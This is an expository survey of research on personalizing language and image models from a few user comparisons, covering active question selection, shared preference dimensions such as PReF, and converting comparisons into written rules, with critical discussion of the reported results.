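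*Efficient Personalization of Generative Models via Optimal Experimental Design* (Schacht, Sheebaelhamd et al., 2026) presents a method for choosing all the questions an image generator will ask a user before the user answers any. Which questions are most informative depends on the user's taste, which is still unknown, so the method treats every option in a question as equally likely to be chosen. It needed fewer questions than random selection to learn the tastes of simulated users, some of them simulated by a language model. Fixing the questions in advance saves waiting time, but it prevents the method from following up on a surprising answer.

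### UserAlign and the value of five good questions

Pădurean and colleagues tested chosen questions on many more people. UserAlign picks from 20 text answers or 40 images that a model generated for one request, such as "What should I cook for dinner tonight?" Half of these candidates are ordinary outputs. For the other half, the model first lists different interests a user might have, then produces one candidate for each. A separate network turns every candidate into a list of numbers, 64 for a text and 512 for an image, and UserAlign represents the user's taste as a set of weights on those numbers.

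The system keeps a confidence set of all the weights that fit the answers nearly as well as the best-fitting ones. If people's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, the set contains the true weights with 95% probability. But it shrinks very slowly because it allows for any answer being a mistake. In a simulation with food answers, a version that used only this set had usually not picked a winner after 199 comparisons. UserAlign therefore treats every answer as correct and discards all weights that contradict any of them. If no weights are left, it uses the best-fitting ones.

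With that assumption and no margin for error, UserAlign stopped after 19 food comparisons on average when a language model played the user. A knockout tournament among 20 unrelated drafts also takes 19. Describing each answer with 64 numbers didn't reduce the count, because 20 answers described this way can generally be ranked in any order. The numbers did help the system find a good answer early. With a larger margin for error, it asked about two questions on average, and its choice still beat the default answer 85% of the time.

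The human study had 960 participants from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half played a character from a short description, and the other half followed their own taste. Each person made 10 comparisons of food answers or 20 of images. The system chose the pairs for some people and drew them at random for others. At the end, everyone compared the model's default output with the resulting picks and with one candidate drawn at random. The table shows how often people who followed their own taste preferred each pick to the default.

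| How the system made its pick | Food, after 5 comparisons | Food, after 10 | Images, after 10 | Images, after 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random, ignoring the comparisons | 43.8% | 43.8% | 42.3% | 42.3% |
| From random comparisons | 73.3% | 76.7% | 78.3% | 79.2% |
| From chosen comparisons | 79.2% | 85.8% | 79.8% | 82.4% |

Random comparisons produced most of the improvement. For food, five random comparisons raised the win rate by almost 30 points, and choosing the five instead of picking them at random added about 6 more. Each of these results comes from 120 people, so a 6-point difference could easily be chance. The 9-point difference after ten comparisons is more convincing but not conclusive, and the differences for images are small. Choosing the comparisons helped more when people played a character. In that case, the win rate for food after ten comparisons was 89.2% with chosen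 comparisons and 78.3% with random ones.

Part of the advantage may also come from how UserAlign asks its questions. It repeats the current favourite in each new question until the user prefers another answer, so by the end people may have picked the same answer several times. Someone who has chosen a mushroom risotto four times in a row may choose it again over the default out of consistency.

The assumption that people never err looks risky given the memory study, which suggested that each answer is right about 80% of the time. At that rate, the chance of ten right answers in a row is about 11%. Pădurean and colleagues argue that people's preferences are clear and stable within a short session about one request. The results suggest that mistakes did little harm in this task, perhaps because people err mostly between similar options. A mistake then eliminates the best candidate but leaves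 one they like nearly as much, and the pick only has to beat the default.

These experiments test how well a system can select from a list of options that a model wrote for one request. As with the 1,024 ready-made profiles, the user's answers can only pick an option already on the list. UserAlign also handles every request separately, so nothing it learns from one carries over to the next. An email user could get a good reply to the late supplier after five comparisons, but would then have to start again for the condolence note.

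### Why random pairs sometimes do as well

The evidence is less encouraging when the answers are used to train a model. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested active selection in online DPO. In this method, a language model writes several responses to each prompt, a judge labels some pairs of them, and training updates the model before the next round. The judges were other AI models, and the training prompts came from sets of 10,000 examples about harmlessness, helpfulness or instruction following.

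One selection method first takes the prompts for which the model is least certain what to write. From these it picks the response pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, which DPO calculates from how much training has changed each response's probability. Compared with choosing pairs at random, this did not meaningfully raise the trained model's win rate against the original model, and each round took about 20 times as long. It did make training more stable for one small model, Gemma 2B, which sometimes lost much of its general ability when trained on random pairs.

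Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, get a better result from choosing pairs. For every available pair, their method estimates the difference in reward and a margin of error. If the difference is larger than the margin, the system can already tell which response people prefer, and it doesn't ask. Otherwise it asks about the pair with the most uncertainty left to resolve:

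remaining uncertainty = margin of error − size of the estimated difference

Some other methods choose pairs by the margin of error alone, so they keep selecting pairs whose winner is already clear. Zhao and Jun give an example in which each of d pairs tests a different weight. The difference in reward is a small number ε for one pair and 1 for all the others. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a method that uses only the margin of error needs a number of labels proportional to d/ε², while theirs needs a number proportional to d + 1/ε². For 64 pairs and ε = 0.1, those formulas give 6,400 and 164.

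In tests on a public dataset of human judgements about helpful and harmless responses, the method predicted held-out choices better than random selection and four other methods, on average over 50 runs. The resulting reward models were also better at picking one response out of eight, as scored by two other reward models, although some of those gains could be due to chance. The method collected labels in batches of 50, so the first batch alone had ten times as many labels as the email user gave in total.

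The results may disagree partly because the selection rules differ. A large difference in implied reward means the model already strongly favors one response. If the model is right, the judge's answer adds little, and Zhao and Jun's method would often skip such a pair. Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one way of choosing pairs, so their result doesn't rule out gains from other methods.

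The systems also differed in what they learned. Zhao and Jun kept the language model fixed and learned only the weights of a final layer, so they could calculate how much each label would narrow down those weights. In online DPO, training changes the model that writes the responses, and a pair that looks informative in one round may matter less in the next. Oh and colleagues suggest that the model's fresh responses are already varied and relevant enough for it to learn well from random pairs.

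The benefit of choosing which comparison to ask next probably also depends on the number of answers. In UserAlign, one useless question out of five wastes a fifth of the user's effort. Over thousands of labels, random pairs will cover most of what matters, and a few useless ones make little difference.

Finally, the AI judges in the DPO study applied general standards such as helpfulness. A pretrained model may need only a small adjustment to meet these standards, and almost any pair can provide it. An individual's unusual wish may show up in very few pairs. If condolence notes make up one email in 500, random pairs will almost never reveal what the user wants in them, while a system that estimates the user's preferences might be unusual there can ask about them immediately. Choosing questions should therefore be most valuable when one person gives a few answers and wants something uncommon,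 but none of these studies varied one of these differences while holding the others fixed.

### Letting a language model propose the features

A system can ask a well-chosen question only about differences that its features describe. For robots, researchers can write a short list of features by hand. In *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024) use a language model to write the list in a system called OPEN, which they tested on recommending news articles.

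OPEN first asks GPT-4 for ten features that might matter to readers, such as whether an article discusses science, and for a ranking of their importance. The ranking sets the prior. Features near the top get a wider range of possible weights, so the system starts out less certain about them and tends to ask about them first. Each option in a question has two of the ten features, which allows 45 options and 990 possible pairs. A Bayesian program picks the pair for which the reader's answer is expected to give the most information. GPT-4 then writes that pair as a question in ordinary language, with an invented example for each option, and the program updates the weights after the reader answers.

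About 40 people tried each version of the system. They answered questions for five minutes, then chose between two New York Times articles 15 times. The researchers measured how much the predictions of those choices improved over the session, giving more weight to early improvement. When the Bayesian program made the predictions, they improved more with its own questions than with pairwise questions chosen by GPT-4. Given the same questions and answers, the program also predicted people's choices better than GPT-4 did. This fits with the flight experiment, where a language model without special training made poor use of a user's earlier choices, though GPT-4 is now an old model.

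The comparison also included open questions, which people answered in their own words. When GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions worked far better than either kind of pairwise question. An answer such as "I read anything about space, but I skip the election coverage" can cover several features, including some that nobody had listed. Handa and colleagues nevertheless report that the complete OPEN system did better than the earlier methods they tested.

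In OPEN, GPT-4 generates the list of ten features that readers' answers can be about. If a reader mostly cares whether an article is funny and humour isn't on the list, the program's questions can't cover it.

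## Experiments that borrow structure from other people's comparisons

In OPEN, GPT-4 guessed which features might matter to readers. A developer with comparisons from many earlier users can instead look at how those users differed. If a few dimensions explain most of the differences, the system can describe a new user by their position on each dimension and needs only enough answers to find those positions.

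### Three dimensions and five answers

Suppose thousands of people have compared email drafts, and their answers differ mainly along three dimensions: length, formality and caution (how much a draft hedges). The reward for a draft is then

reward = L × length + F × formality + C × caution

The three measurements are the same for everyone, and only the weights L, F and C vary from user to user. A negative L means the user prefers shorter drafts. The email user now answers five comparisons without a mistake.

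| Draft A compared with draft B | User's choice | What the answer shows |
|---|---|---|
| One point longer | B | L is negative |
| One point more formal | B | F is negative |
| One point more cautious | A | C is positive |
| One point longer and one point more cautious | A | Caution matters more than brevity |
| One point shorter and one point more formal | A | Brevity matters more than informality |

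The answers show which way the user leans on each dimension and how the three rank in importance. There are 48 possible combinations of leanings and rankings, and five answers can distinguish at most 32, so some users would need a sixth question.

The weights also apply to kinds of email that weren't in the pairs. If one reply to the journalist is two points longer and two points more cautious than another, the system can infer that the user will prefer it. If it is two points longer but only one point more cautious, the system can't tell from the answers whether the user cares enough about caution, which would have to matter more than twice as much as brevity. It then has to rely on the typical ratio among earlier users.

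This model can't represent a preference for short business emails and long condolence notes, because it has only one weight for length. After five business pairs, the assistant will shorten condolence notes too. If the developer adds condolence pairs, the user will choose the longer drafts in those, and the fitted weight will end up near zero. The assistant will then ignore length everywhere, although the user cares about it in both kinds of email.

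Dimensions that a network learns from data can be less rigid, because the network can take into account the request as well as the draft. If earlier users who liked short business emails also tended to like long condolence notes, a single dimension could represent both tastes. A new user's comparisons determine where that user falls on the dimensions learned from earlier users. Like the prior correlation between the two brevity weights above, these dimensions determine what a preference in one kind of email implies for another.

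### How many answers a shared map saves

Canal, Mason and colleagues (2022), in *One for All*, calculated how much work users can share. They use the same kind of map as Jamieson and Nowak, and call the user's location on it their ideal point. This time, however, nobody knows in advance how much each feature contributes to distance or how the features interact. With d features, describing this takes d(d + 1)/2 numbers, and each user's ideal point takes another d. If all K users perceive distances in the same way, the average number of answers each of them must give is at least

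d + d(d + 1) / (2K)

With 10 features, one person would have to give at least 65 answers, while 55 people would have to give at least 11 each. With 64 features, one person would have to give at least 2,144 answers, while 2,080 people would have to give at least 65 each.

Other people's answers can therefore supply the map, but each user still has to give at least d answers to locate their own ideal point, however many others take part. These minimums also assume, unrealistically, that each answer gives the exact difference between the two distances. For ordinary choices with mistakes, Canal and colleagues prove limits on the prediction error, and the number of answers needed per user again grows in proportion to d instead of d². A system that collects only five or ten answers from each user therefore needs a shared map with few dimensions.

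### Learning the dimensions from a table of answers

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, present PReF, a method that learns such dimensions for a language model's responses. It starts with a table that has a row for each user, a column for each pair of responses, and an entry for each recorded choice. PReF assumes that the chance of user i preferring response A to B has the form

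P(A over B) = σ(λᵢ · (φ(A) − φ(B)))

Here σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The network φ gives each response a short list of scores, one from each "base reward function", and λᵢ contains the user's weight on each score.

PReF first estimates weights for the users and scores for the pairs with singular value decomposition, a standard way to approximate a large table with a few underlying patterns. A network learns to produce the scores from the text, and further training adjusts the network and the weights together to fit the answers. When Shenfeld and colleagues started from random values instead, the results varied much more from run to run.

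Even unlimited data wouldn't determine a unique set of axes. Only the product of weights and scores affects the predictions, so doubling every score and halving every weight leaves them unchanged. PReF could also replace length and formality with two mixtures of them and get the same predictions by adjusting the weights. It controls the overall scale by penalising large weights, but a learned axis needn't correspond to any one trait. Shenfeld and colleagues asked GPT-4 to label the main directions of variation in data from simulated users. Its labels, such as "Informal vs. Formal", were close to the traits the researchers had given those users.

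For a new user, PReF keeps the base functions fixed and estimates only the weights. To choose the next question, it keeps a matrix H that records how thoroughly earlier questions have tested each direction in the space of weights. It then looks for a pair whose difference in scores, written here as x, maximises

xᵀ H⁻¹ x

This quantity is large when the two responses differ in a way that earlier questions hardly covered. After several questions about length, for example, the next pair would differ in something else. Zhao and Jun's objection to rules based only on the margin of error applies here too, but in simulation, PReF still learned as much from 15 pairs chosen this way as from more than 40 random ones.

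### Users made from seven traits

Shenfeld and colleagues first tested PReF on 84 simulated users. They defined seven attributes, including length, formality, humour and politeness, each with two opposite versions. Each user had a preference on two of them, so one might like concise, formal answers and another humorous, rude ones. GPT-4o played the users and wrote the responses, with instructions to display the same traits. PReF learned eight base functions from most of the users, and the researchers tested it on the rest.

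The table compares PReF with two earlier methods. VPL uses a network to condense a user's answers into a list of numbers that the reward model takes as an extra input. PAL gives each user an ideal point, much as the maps above do.

| Answers from the new user | PReF | VPL | PAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 78% | 56% |
| 10 | 83% | 80% | 59% |
| 20 | 85% | 80% | 61% |

The paper's text describes these scores as AUC-ROC, which measures how well a reward model predicts choices (guessing scores 50%), but the table's caption describes them as win rates against the unpersonalised model. Either way, most of the benefit came from the first ten answers. A reward model trained only on one user's answers needed more than 500 of them to reach its full performance.

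These test users differed in exactly the way the method assumes. Telling 84 users apart takes only 6.4 bits, so seven ideal questions with error-free answers could nearly always identify a user. Each new user had a new combination of traits, but PReF's training data already included other users with each of those traits.

A second test used more varied profiles, drawn from the PRISM dataset. PReF needs many people to judge the same pair, which PRISM's participants didn't do, so Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-4o simulate about 1,500 of them from their self-reported values, background and habits. This produced about 110,000 simulated answers. In comparisons judged by a language model, PReF's responses beat unpersonalised ones 76.7% of the time after five answers from a new user and 80.2% after ten. The researchers had selected controversial prompts and had a model rewrite one response in each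 pair to suit a particular simulated user. Both steps probably made differences in taste easier to detect.

The last test involved 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT. Each made 15 comparisons for PReF to learn from and 15 more for the evaluation. Each evaluation pair contained GPT-4o's ordinary answer and a rewritten version that PReF had selected for that person. Volunteers preferred the rewritten version 67% of the time (95% confidence interval: 57% to 77%).

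PReF placed real volunteers in a space whose axes came from the 84 simulated users, and so from GPT-4o's representation of seven attributes. Some volunteers almost always preferred the rewritten answer, while others were nearly indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues suggest that the axes may not have captured any change that would improve the default answer for the indifferent volunteers. The study also didn't test a rewrite chosen for the average volunteer, so part of the 67% could come from a change that most of them liked, such as a more confident tone, which a system could make without the 15 questions.

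### Smaller gains with real raters

*One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested personalised reward models on real people's choices. Its method, Meta Reward Modeling, also gives each user weights on shared base functions, but it trains those functions for quick adaptation. Each training step adjusts a common set of starting weights on a tenth of a known user's comparisons and checks the adjusted weights on the other nine tenths. It then changes the base functions and the starting weights so that the same small adjustment would have worked better. Users whose choices the model predicts badly count for more in training.

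In two tests, Cai and colleagues trained on half the people and measured how many of the other half's choices each method predicted. One test used the PRISM participants' own ratings, from 1,287 people with about six conversations each. The other used 40 people who had compared summaries of Reddit posts, with 50 comparisons from each new user used to adapt to that person.

| Reward model | PRISM, unseen users | Reddit summaries, unseen users |
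|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 64.2% | 67.8% |
| LoRe | 63.1% | 68.6% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 64.9% | 69.0% |
| Meta Reward Modeling with newer text representations | 65.2% | 69.6% |

Personalisation added only one or two percentage points. LoRe, which resembles PReF in fitting each user's weights on shared base functions, did worse on PRISM than a single model for everyone. For every method Cai and colleagues tested on unseen users, accuracy rose steadily with the number of examples per user. Meta Reward Modeling led throughout, while LoRe improved noticeably only once it had more examples. Cai and colleagues attribute Meta Reward Modeling's lead to its starting weights, which contain what earlier users had in common. A new user with very few examples therefore gets a model still close to those shared weights.

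These gains are much smaller than those for simulated users. Shenfeld and colleagues reported that, with fewer than ten answers per user, PReF's AUC-ROC was 10–15% higher than a shared model's. The figures aren't directly comparable because the measures and pairs were different, but simulated people's preferences seem far easier to infer than real people's. GPT-4o, which played the simulated users, works from a short description and probably answers more consistently than people do. If the PRISM participants' answers were right about 80% of the time, as the memory study suggested for its own participants, even a perfect model of their preferences would predict only about 80% of their choices. The best models are about 15 points below that, and part of the gap may be due to individual taste that a few conversations don't reveal.

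Real ratings also seem to support fewer dimensions than simulated ones. Cai and colleagues used two base functions because adding more made no noticeable difference. With only one, every user would rank responses in the same order or its reverse. Adding the second improved accuracy only slightly. On the simulated PRISM participants, PReF kept improving noticeably until it had about six base functions.

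For the tenth of PRISM users whose choices the method predicted worst, accuracy was about 38%, which is lower than guessing. Chance probably explains some of these low scores, since each user had only a few conversations in the test and the researchers picked out the group by its results. Other users in the group may have tastes that the shared functions can't represent. Cai and colleagues measured only how well the reward models predicted choices, so their results don't show whether these users would have liked the responses of an assistant that used such a model.

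### Borrowing from earlier tasks

Robotics researchers had already applied the same kind of meta-learning to comparisons, using earlier tasks instead of earlier people. In *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, Hejna and Sadigh (2022) trained a reward model on ten tasks for a simulated robot arm, then adapted it to six new ones, such as opening a drawer. Their method learned almost all six with a twentieth of the answers needed by an earlier method, PEBBLE. PEBBLE used 25,000 answers for the drawer, and a twentieth of that is still 1,250. A program supplied the answers by checking which clip had the higher true reward, so they fit the method's assumptions and contained no mistakes.

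Hejna and Sadigh then used answers from real people. The system chose pairs of clips on which several copies of the reward model disagreed, but people often couldn't see any difference between the two clips. The researchers let participants skip such questions and added more random pairs.

PEBBLE made some progress on closing a door from people's answers, but it never learned to close a window. Hejna and Sadigh think it did better on the door because a robot can close one by slamming its arm into it. Their own reward model had learned from earlier tasks to favour grasping the handle first, which they cite as a case where pretraining constrained the new reward too much. They expect training from scratch to work better for a task very unlike the earlier ones. The same should hold for an email user whose wishes differ in kind from earlier users', but training from scratch takes far more than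 five answers.

### Intervals that cover the truth without getting narrower

A developer can also choose the axes directly. Bayesian Pairwise Merging (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Missing Coefficients*) uses no comparisons from other people. For each of three writing tasks, the researchers picked 16 to 29 measures of quality or style, such as readability and imagery for stories, and trained one specialised model to score well on each. A user's comparisons then give a posterior for how much each measure matters to that user. The system builds a personal model by averaging the specialised models' parameters, weighted by the posterior means. Before the user makes any comparisons, all the specialised models have equal weight.

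The test users were language models playing described users, such as an emergency doctor who wants the most urgent finding first and as briefly as possible. After 100 comparisons, they preferred the personal model to the equal blend in 91.7% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77.1% for image captions and 64.3% for stories. Ten comparisons were enough for some improvement in all three tasks.

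These simulated users didn't choose by the method's own formula, but they were unusually consistent because the researchers showed them each pair in both orders and kept only the comparisons with the same clear winner both times. Their preferences also depended on wording. After the researchers paraphrased the description of a ward doctor, the model fitted to that doctor won only 34.5% of decided cases against the one fitted to the emergency doctor. The only human judge was one of the researchers, who evaluated captions in two assigned roles.

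The posterior also shows how uncertain the system is about each weight. Shen and colleagues tested its 90% intervals, ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time. They drew the users' true weights from the method's own prior and generated answers with the method's own version of the Bradley–Terry formula. The intervals are for the weights divided by a "temperature", which is higher for users who choose more randomly.

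| Basis for the interval | Coverage, 10 comparisons | Average width, 10 | Coverage, 25 comparisons | Average width, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior and the user's answers | 88.9% | 0.176 | 89.2% | 0.191 |
| Prior alone | 89.8% | 0.171 | 89.9% | 0.171 |

Coverage close to 90% mainly confirms that the intervals were calculated correctly. It doesn't show that the system has learned the weights, because the prior alone did just as well with slightly narrower intervals. When users are drawn from the prior and answer by the assumed formula, correctly calculated 90% Bayesian intervals have 90% coverage on average, however many answers the users give. For example, if 90% of users want emails of between 30 and 200 words, a system can give that range for everybody and be right 90% of the time without asking a question.

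The width of the posterior is the better sign of how much the answers narrowed down a user's weights, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that it didn't shrink. Ten comparisons can inform at most ten directions in the space of weights, and every task had at least 16 weights. The answers can shift the centre of the posterior without narrowing it, which is presumably how ten answers improved the personal models.

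Coverage fell when the prior was wrong. With a prior twice as concentrated around equal weights as the users' true distribution, intervals for the weights contained the true value only 71–77% of the time. Average coverage can also be high when the interval for the most important weight is wrong. If a reader cares almost entirely about one of the 16 story measures, missing that weight but capturing the other 15 still gives 94% coverage. In simulations where one weight made up 80% of the total, average coverage was between 94% and 97%.

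The prior made the estimated weights more stable from one small set of answers to another, but the simulated users usually preferred the models that Shen and colleagues got by fitting the same choice model without a prior. With 100 comparisons, Bayesian Pairwise Merging won only 28% of decided cases against that simpler method on radiology summaries. The descriptions gave these simulated users strong and simple tastes, which favor systems far from the equal blend. A real user with milder tastes might be better served by a system closer to it.

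## Experiments that turn comparisons into written instructions

A system can also store what it learns about a user as sentences instead of weights. A language model might infer the rule "keep emails short" from the email user's five choices and add it to the assistant's prompt. The user could read that rule and object to it, which is hard to do with a list of weights.

This reverses an earlier technique, constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles (the constitution) and a language model judges responses by it. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, start from people's judgements and look for principles that would reproduce them. Their method has five steps:

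1. A language model reads each pair, sees which option won, and proposes several rules that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. The program groups rules with similar meanings.
3. It keeps one rule from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to every pair and records which option the rule favours, or that the rule is irrelevant.
5. The program drops rules that rarely apply or that don't help predict the choices, and keeps the few with the best record.

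A language model can then follow the surviving rules when it judges new pairs or writes new responses.

### Rules that oppose the model's habits

Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of human judgements about general requests. They derived rules from 65 pairs and tested them on another 65. With the original labels, GPT-4o agreed with people about as often without the rules as with them. The researchers then reversed every label, so that the "preferred" response was the one people had rejected. GPT-4o agreed with these labels 27% of the time without rules and 66% with them. Agreement was 41% when the researchers picked rules at random instead of choosing them by testing.

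Some of that gain may come from the model rather than from what the rules cover. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few rules that go against a model's habits can bring out an "opposite persona", which reverses the model's judgement even on pairs that no rule addresses. Someone who picks the blunter email draft a few times could get an assistant that is blunt in ways they never chose.

The team also wrote three personal rules for each of two users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers to their own questions. The two users had made 9 and 12 choices and had clearly different tastes. Each user's rules helped GPT-4o reproduce that user's choices, but worked less well for the other user. The team tested the rules on the same choices that had produced them, so the results don't show whether the rules can predict new choices.

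### Twenty pairs against a thousand

*Towards Spec Learning* (Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka, 2026) adapts the method to write prompts. The user supplies a brief instruction and about 20 comparisons. One language model proposes rules, and the program merges and tests them. A language model then turns the remaining rules into a system prompt of 150 to 300 words, which applies to every request.

The team compared three versions of Qwen 2.5 32B: the plain model, the same model with the compiled prompt, and a version trained with DPO on about 1,000 pairs. They used seven datasets, covering mathematics, code correctness, code security, technical questions, therapy responses, common misconceptions and general helpfulness. Another language model, GLM-5.1, judged the responses and preferred the prompted model to the DPO model 75% of the time on average. This average uses the best of three rule-writing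 models for each dataset, and a developer couldn't know in advance which one that would be. When the same rule-writing model was used for every dataset, the average was 69% to 71%.

The size of that win is hard to interpret because no people judged the responses and the judge's other verdicts don't fit with it. The judge preferred the prompted model to the plain one 70% of the time, and the DPO model to the plain one 71% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, those figures would make the prompted and DPO models about equally good. The judge's preferences were also circular (A over B, B over C, but C over A) for 13% to 25% of instructions, depending on the dataset, and random choices would be circular 25% of the time.

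The experiment also didn't test a prompt written from the brief instruction alone. The compiled coding prompt specifies code that runs, with correctly spelled variable names and helpful comments. A language model could probably have written most of that without seeing any comparisons, so we can't tell how much of the advantage came from the 20 pairs.

The way the prompt was written affected the results, even when the comparisons were identical. In an earlier test on five of the datasets, a prompt written as a flowing description of an expert beat DPO 70% of the time, while a numbered list made from the same rules beat it 47% of the time. For therapy responses, the figures were 60% and 11%.

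### More pairs did not reliably help

Krishnan and colleagues also varied the number of pairs from 10 to 50. In this test, Google's Gemma 4 both proposed the rules and judged the responses. The table shows how often the prompted model beat the DPO model.

| Pairs used for the rules | Average of seven datasets | Common misconceptions | General helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.9% | 91% | 40% |
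| 15 | 63.0% | 82% | 37% |
| 20 | 65.0% | 93% | 29% |
| 30 | 58.1% | 27% | 52% |
| 40 | 62.3% | 75% | 33% |
| 50 | 62.3% | 61% | 30% |

The paper's text gives higher averages, 66.4% for 10 pairs and 69.8% for 20, because it leaves out mathematics and general helpfulness. Either way, 10 pairs did almost as well as 20, and going beyond 20 brought no reliable gain, but nobody tested five. The drop from 93% to 27% on misconceptions suggests that results can depend heavily on which pairs the system draws, or on chance in how it writes the rules.

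General helpfulness was the hardest dataset to compress into rules, because its requests have little in common. One compiled list includes instructions to recommend specific foods and "avoid non-food items", which presumably came from one or two conversations about food. With 20 pairs, the prompt beat DPO 29% of the time when Gemma judged and 58% when GLM-5.1 did. Even GLM-5.1 chose the prompted model over the plain one only 55% of the time, which could be chance, but it chose the DPO model over the plain one 70% of the time.

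### What a judge knows without the rules

Another test in the same paper comes closer to measuring what the 20 pairs contributed. A language model predicted which response in each held-out pair the dataset marked as preferred, once without the rules and once by counting how many of the compiled rules each response satisfied.

| Dataset | Correct without rules | Correct with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Code correctness | 98.0% | 98.7% |
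| Code security | 45.0% | 66.7% |
| Therapy responses | 92.0% | 96.0% |
| Technical questions | 74.0% | 69.0% |
| Common misconceptions | 77.3% | 72.7% |
| Average | 77.3% | 80.6% |

Without seeing any of the 20 pairs, the judge predicted 77.3% of the preferences. The rules added 3.3 points, which removed about a seventh of its errors. Nearly all of the improvement came from code security. On the other datasets, the rules lowered the average from 85.3% to 84.1%. The loss on misconceptions was only two of 44 pairs, but the loss on technical questions was about 15 of 300.

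On code security, the judge alone did slightly worse than chance, perhaps because it gave more weight to whether the code worked than to whether it was safe. The pairs supplied information the judge lacked, but the sentence "prefer the more secure code" might have supplied much of it too, and a user could easily put that in the brief instruction.

A prompt that improves a model's predictions only slightly may still greatly improve what it writes. A model may recognise good code when it compares two programs but sometimes fail to write it without being prompted to. In that case, the prompt makes the model use standards it already has, and the comparisons add little information about what the user wants.

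*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found similar gains with rules derived from 70 pairs. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 81.8% to 84.6% for the small model Qwen3-8B, and from 86.3% to 88.9% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Rules from pairs labelled by GPT-4 worked almost as well as rules from pairs labelled by people, reaching 84.4% for Qwen3-8B and 88.0% for Claude. This suggests that the rules mostly describe standards that people and models share. A standard judging prompt that used none of the pairs produced more than half of Claude's gain, but helped Qwen3-8B much less. Model-written rules do not always help, since a reward model in *C2* (2026) became less accurate when it used rules it had generated itself.

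The labels in these tests come from datasets, so they are weak evidence of one person's taste. Most of the labels favor things nearly everyone wants, such as correct code. With the reversed AlpacaEval labels, the model's assumptions are mostly wrong, and rules from 65 pairs raise agreement by 39 points. An email user with unusual wishes should fall between these two extremes.

### The same rules with different readers

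Even a good list of rules doesn't fully determine what a system will do. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of applying the same list to new pairs of responses. In one, a language model read all the rules and picked a response. In the other, a model applied each rule separately and the majority won. The two methods picked the same response only 73% of the time. The first matched people's choices 64.5% of the time and the second 60.7%.

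A list such as "be brief" and "be considerate" doesn't settle which rule matters more in a condolence note. A majority vote treats them equally, while a language model can weigh them by its own standards. Clifford and colleagues conclude that some of the accuracy comes from the language model rather than the rules. When they rewrote vague rules and discarded poor ones, agreement between the two methods rose to 78% and the gap in accuracy nearly closed.

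Models also apply individual rules differently. When two models both marked a rule as relevant to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured about 73% of the time. A single model gave the same answer about 81% of the time when it repeated the task, so part of the disagreement comes from inconsistency within each model. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than guessing on the reversed AlpacaEval labels, even with the same rules that worked for GPT-4o.

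### Two rules for the same five choices

Suppose the email user's five choices were these:

| Email | Draft the user chose | Draft the user rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Late supplier | Asks for a new date | Adds good wishes and says how worried the user is |
| Declining a meeting | Says no | Adds two sentences of regret |
| Thanking a colleague | One line of thanks | Adds a paragraph about how touched the user was |
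| Unpaid invoice | Gives the amount and the due date | Adds an apology for asking |
| Visitor's directions | Longer, with address and parking | Shorter, with a warm welcome |

The rule "be as brief as possible, but include what the reader needs in order to act" explains all five, and so does "stick to facts and keep feelings to a minimum". Both rules would get a perfect score in step 4 of Findeis and colleagues' method. But under the first rule, the salary negotiation email should be short and include a figure, while the second allows two pages of achievements. The condolence note could contain two warm sentences under the first rule, but would have to leave out most of what such a note is meant to express under the second.

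The assistant could show the user both rules and ask which is closer to what they want. The answer also carries at most one bit, but it decides between two rules that the five comparisons couldn't tell apart. The user might also write a correction, such as "I'm brief at work, but not with someone who is grieving", which covers a situation that none of the five pairs included. Or the assistant could ask for one more comparison on which the rules disagree, such as between a long, factual salary email and a short, friendly one.

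*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case in which a user wrote "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response asked the user to rephrase the message in English. The other was longer and asked what the two unknown words meant. An annotator preferred the longer response and gave a written explanation about tone, calling the request for English dismissive. The choice alone would also fit a rule in favour of detail.

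Bell and colleagues built a list of ten rules, half from written reasons for choices and half from general statements about how AI should behave. When 51 people compared it with a list inferred from choices alone, 41 preferred it for their own use. The survey can't separate the effect of the reasons from that of the general statements. When other participants rated the rules one at a time, the two lists received similar ratings.

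The general statements can cover principles that comparisons miss. Bell and colleagues point out that principles a model already follows will rarely come up when people compare its responses. If every draft the email user sees is honest, their choices between drafts can't show that they care about honesty. Words related to fairness appeared in 0.7% of the written reasons and 11.5% of the general statements, although the reasons and statements came from different people answering different questions.

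### Letting users correct the rules

*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested whether corrections improve predictions. In one experiment, 450 people each made 20 choices about moral dilemmas, and in another, 449 people each made 20 choices between films. Before the experiments, a language model proposed reasons for choosing different options and condensed them into ten named dimensions, such as privacy for dilemmas and emotional depth for films.

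Some participants only made choices. After each choice, the others saw what the system inferred about them on three dimensions, for example that they love emotional depth. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could change it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The system centred its prior for the person's weights on these edits, then updated that prior using their choices. The table shows the change in accuracy on choices the system hadn't used, in percentage points.

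| Change to the system | Dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Named dimensions instead of ten random ones | +8.1 | +6.8 |
| Adding the option to keep or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Adding the option to change them on a scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

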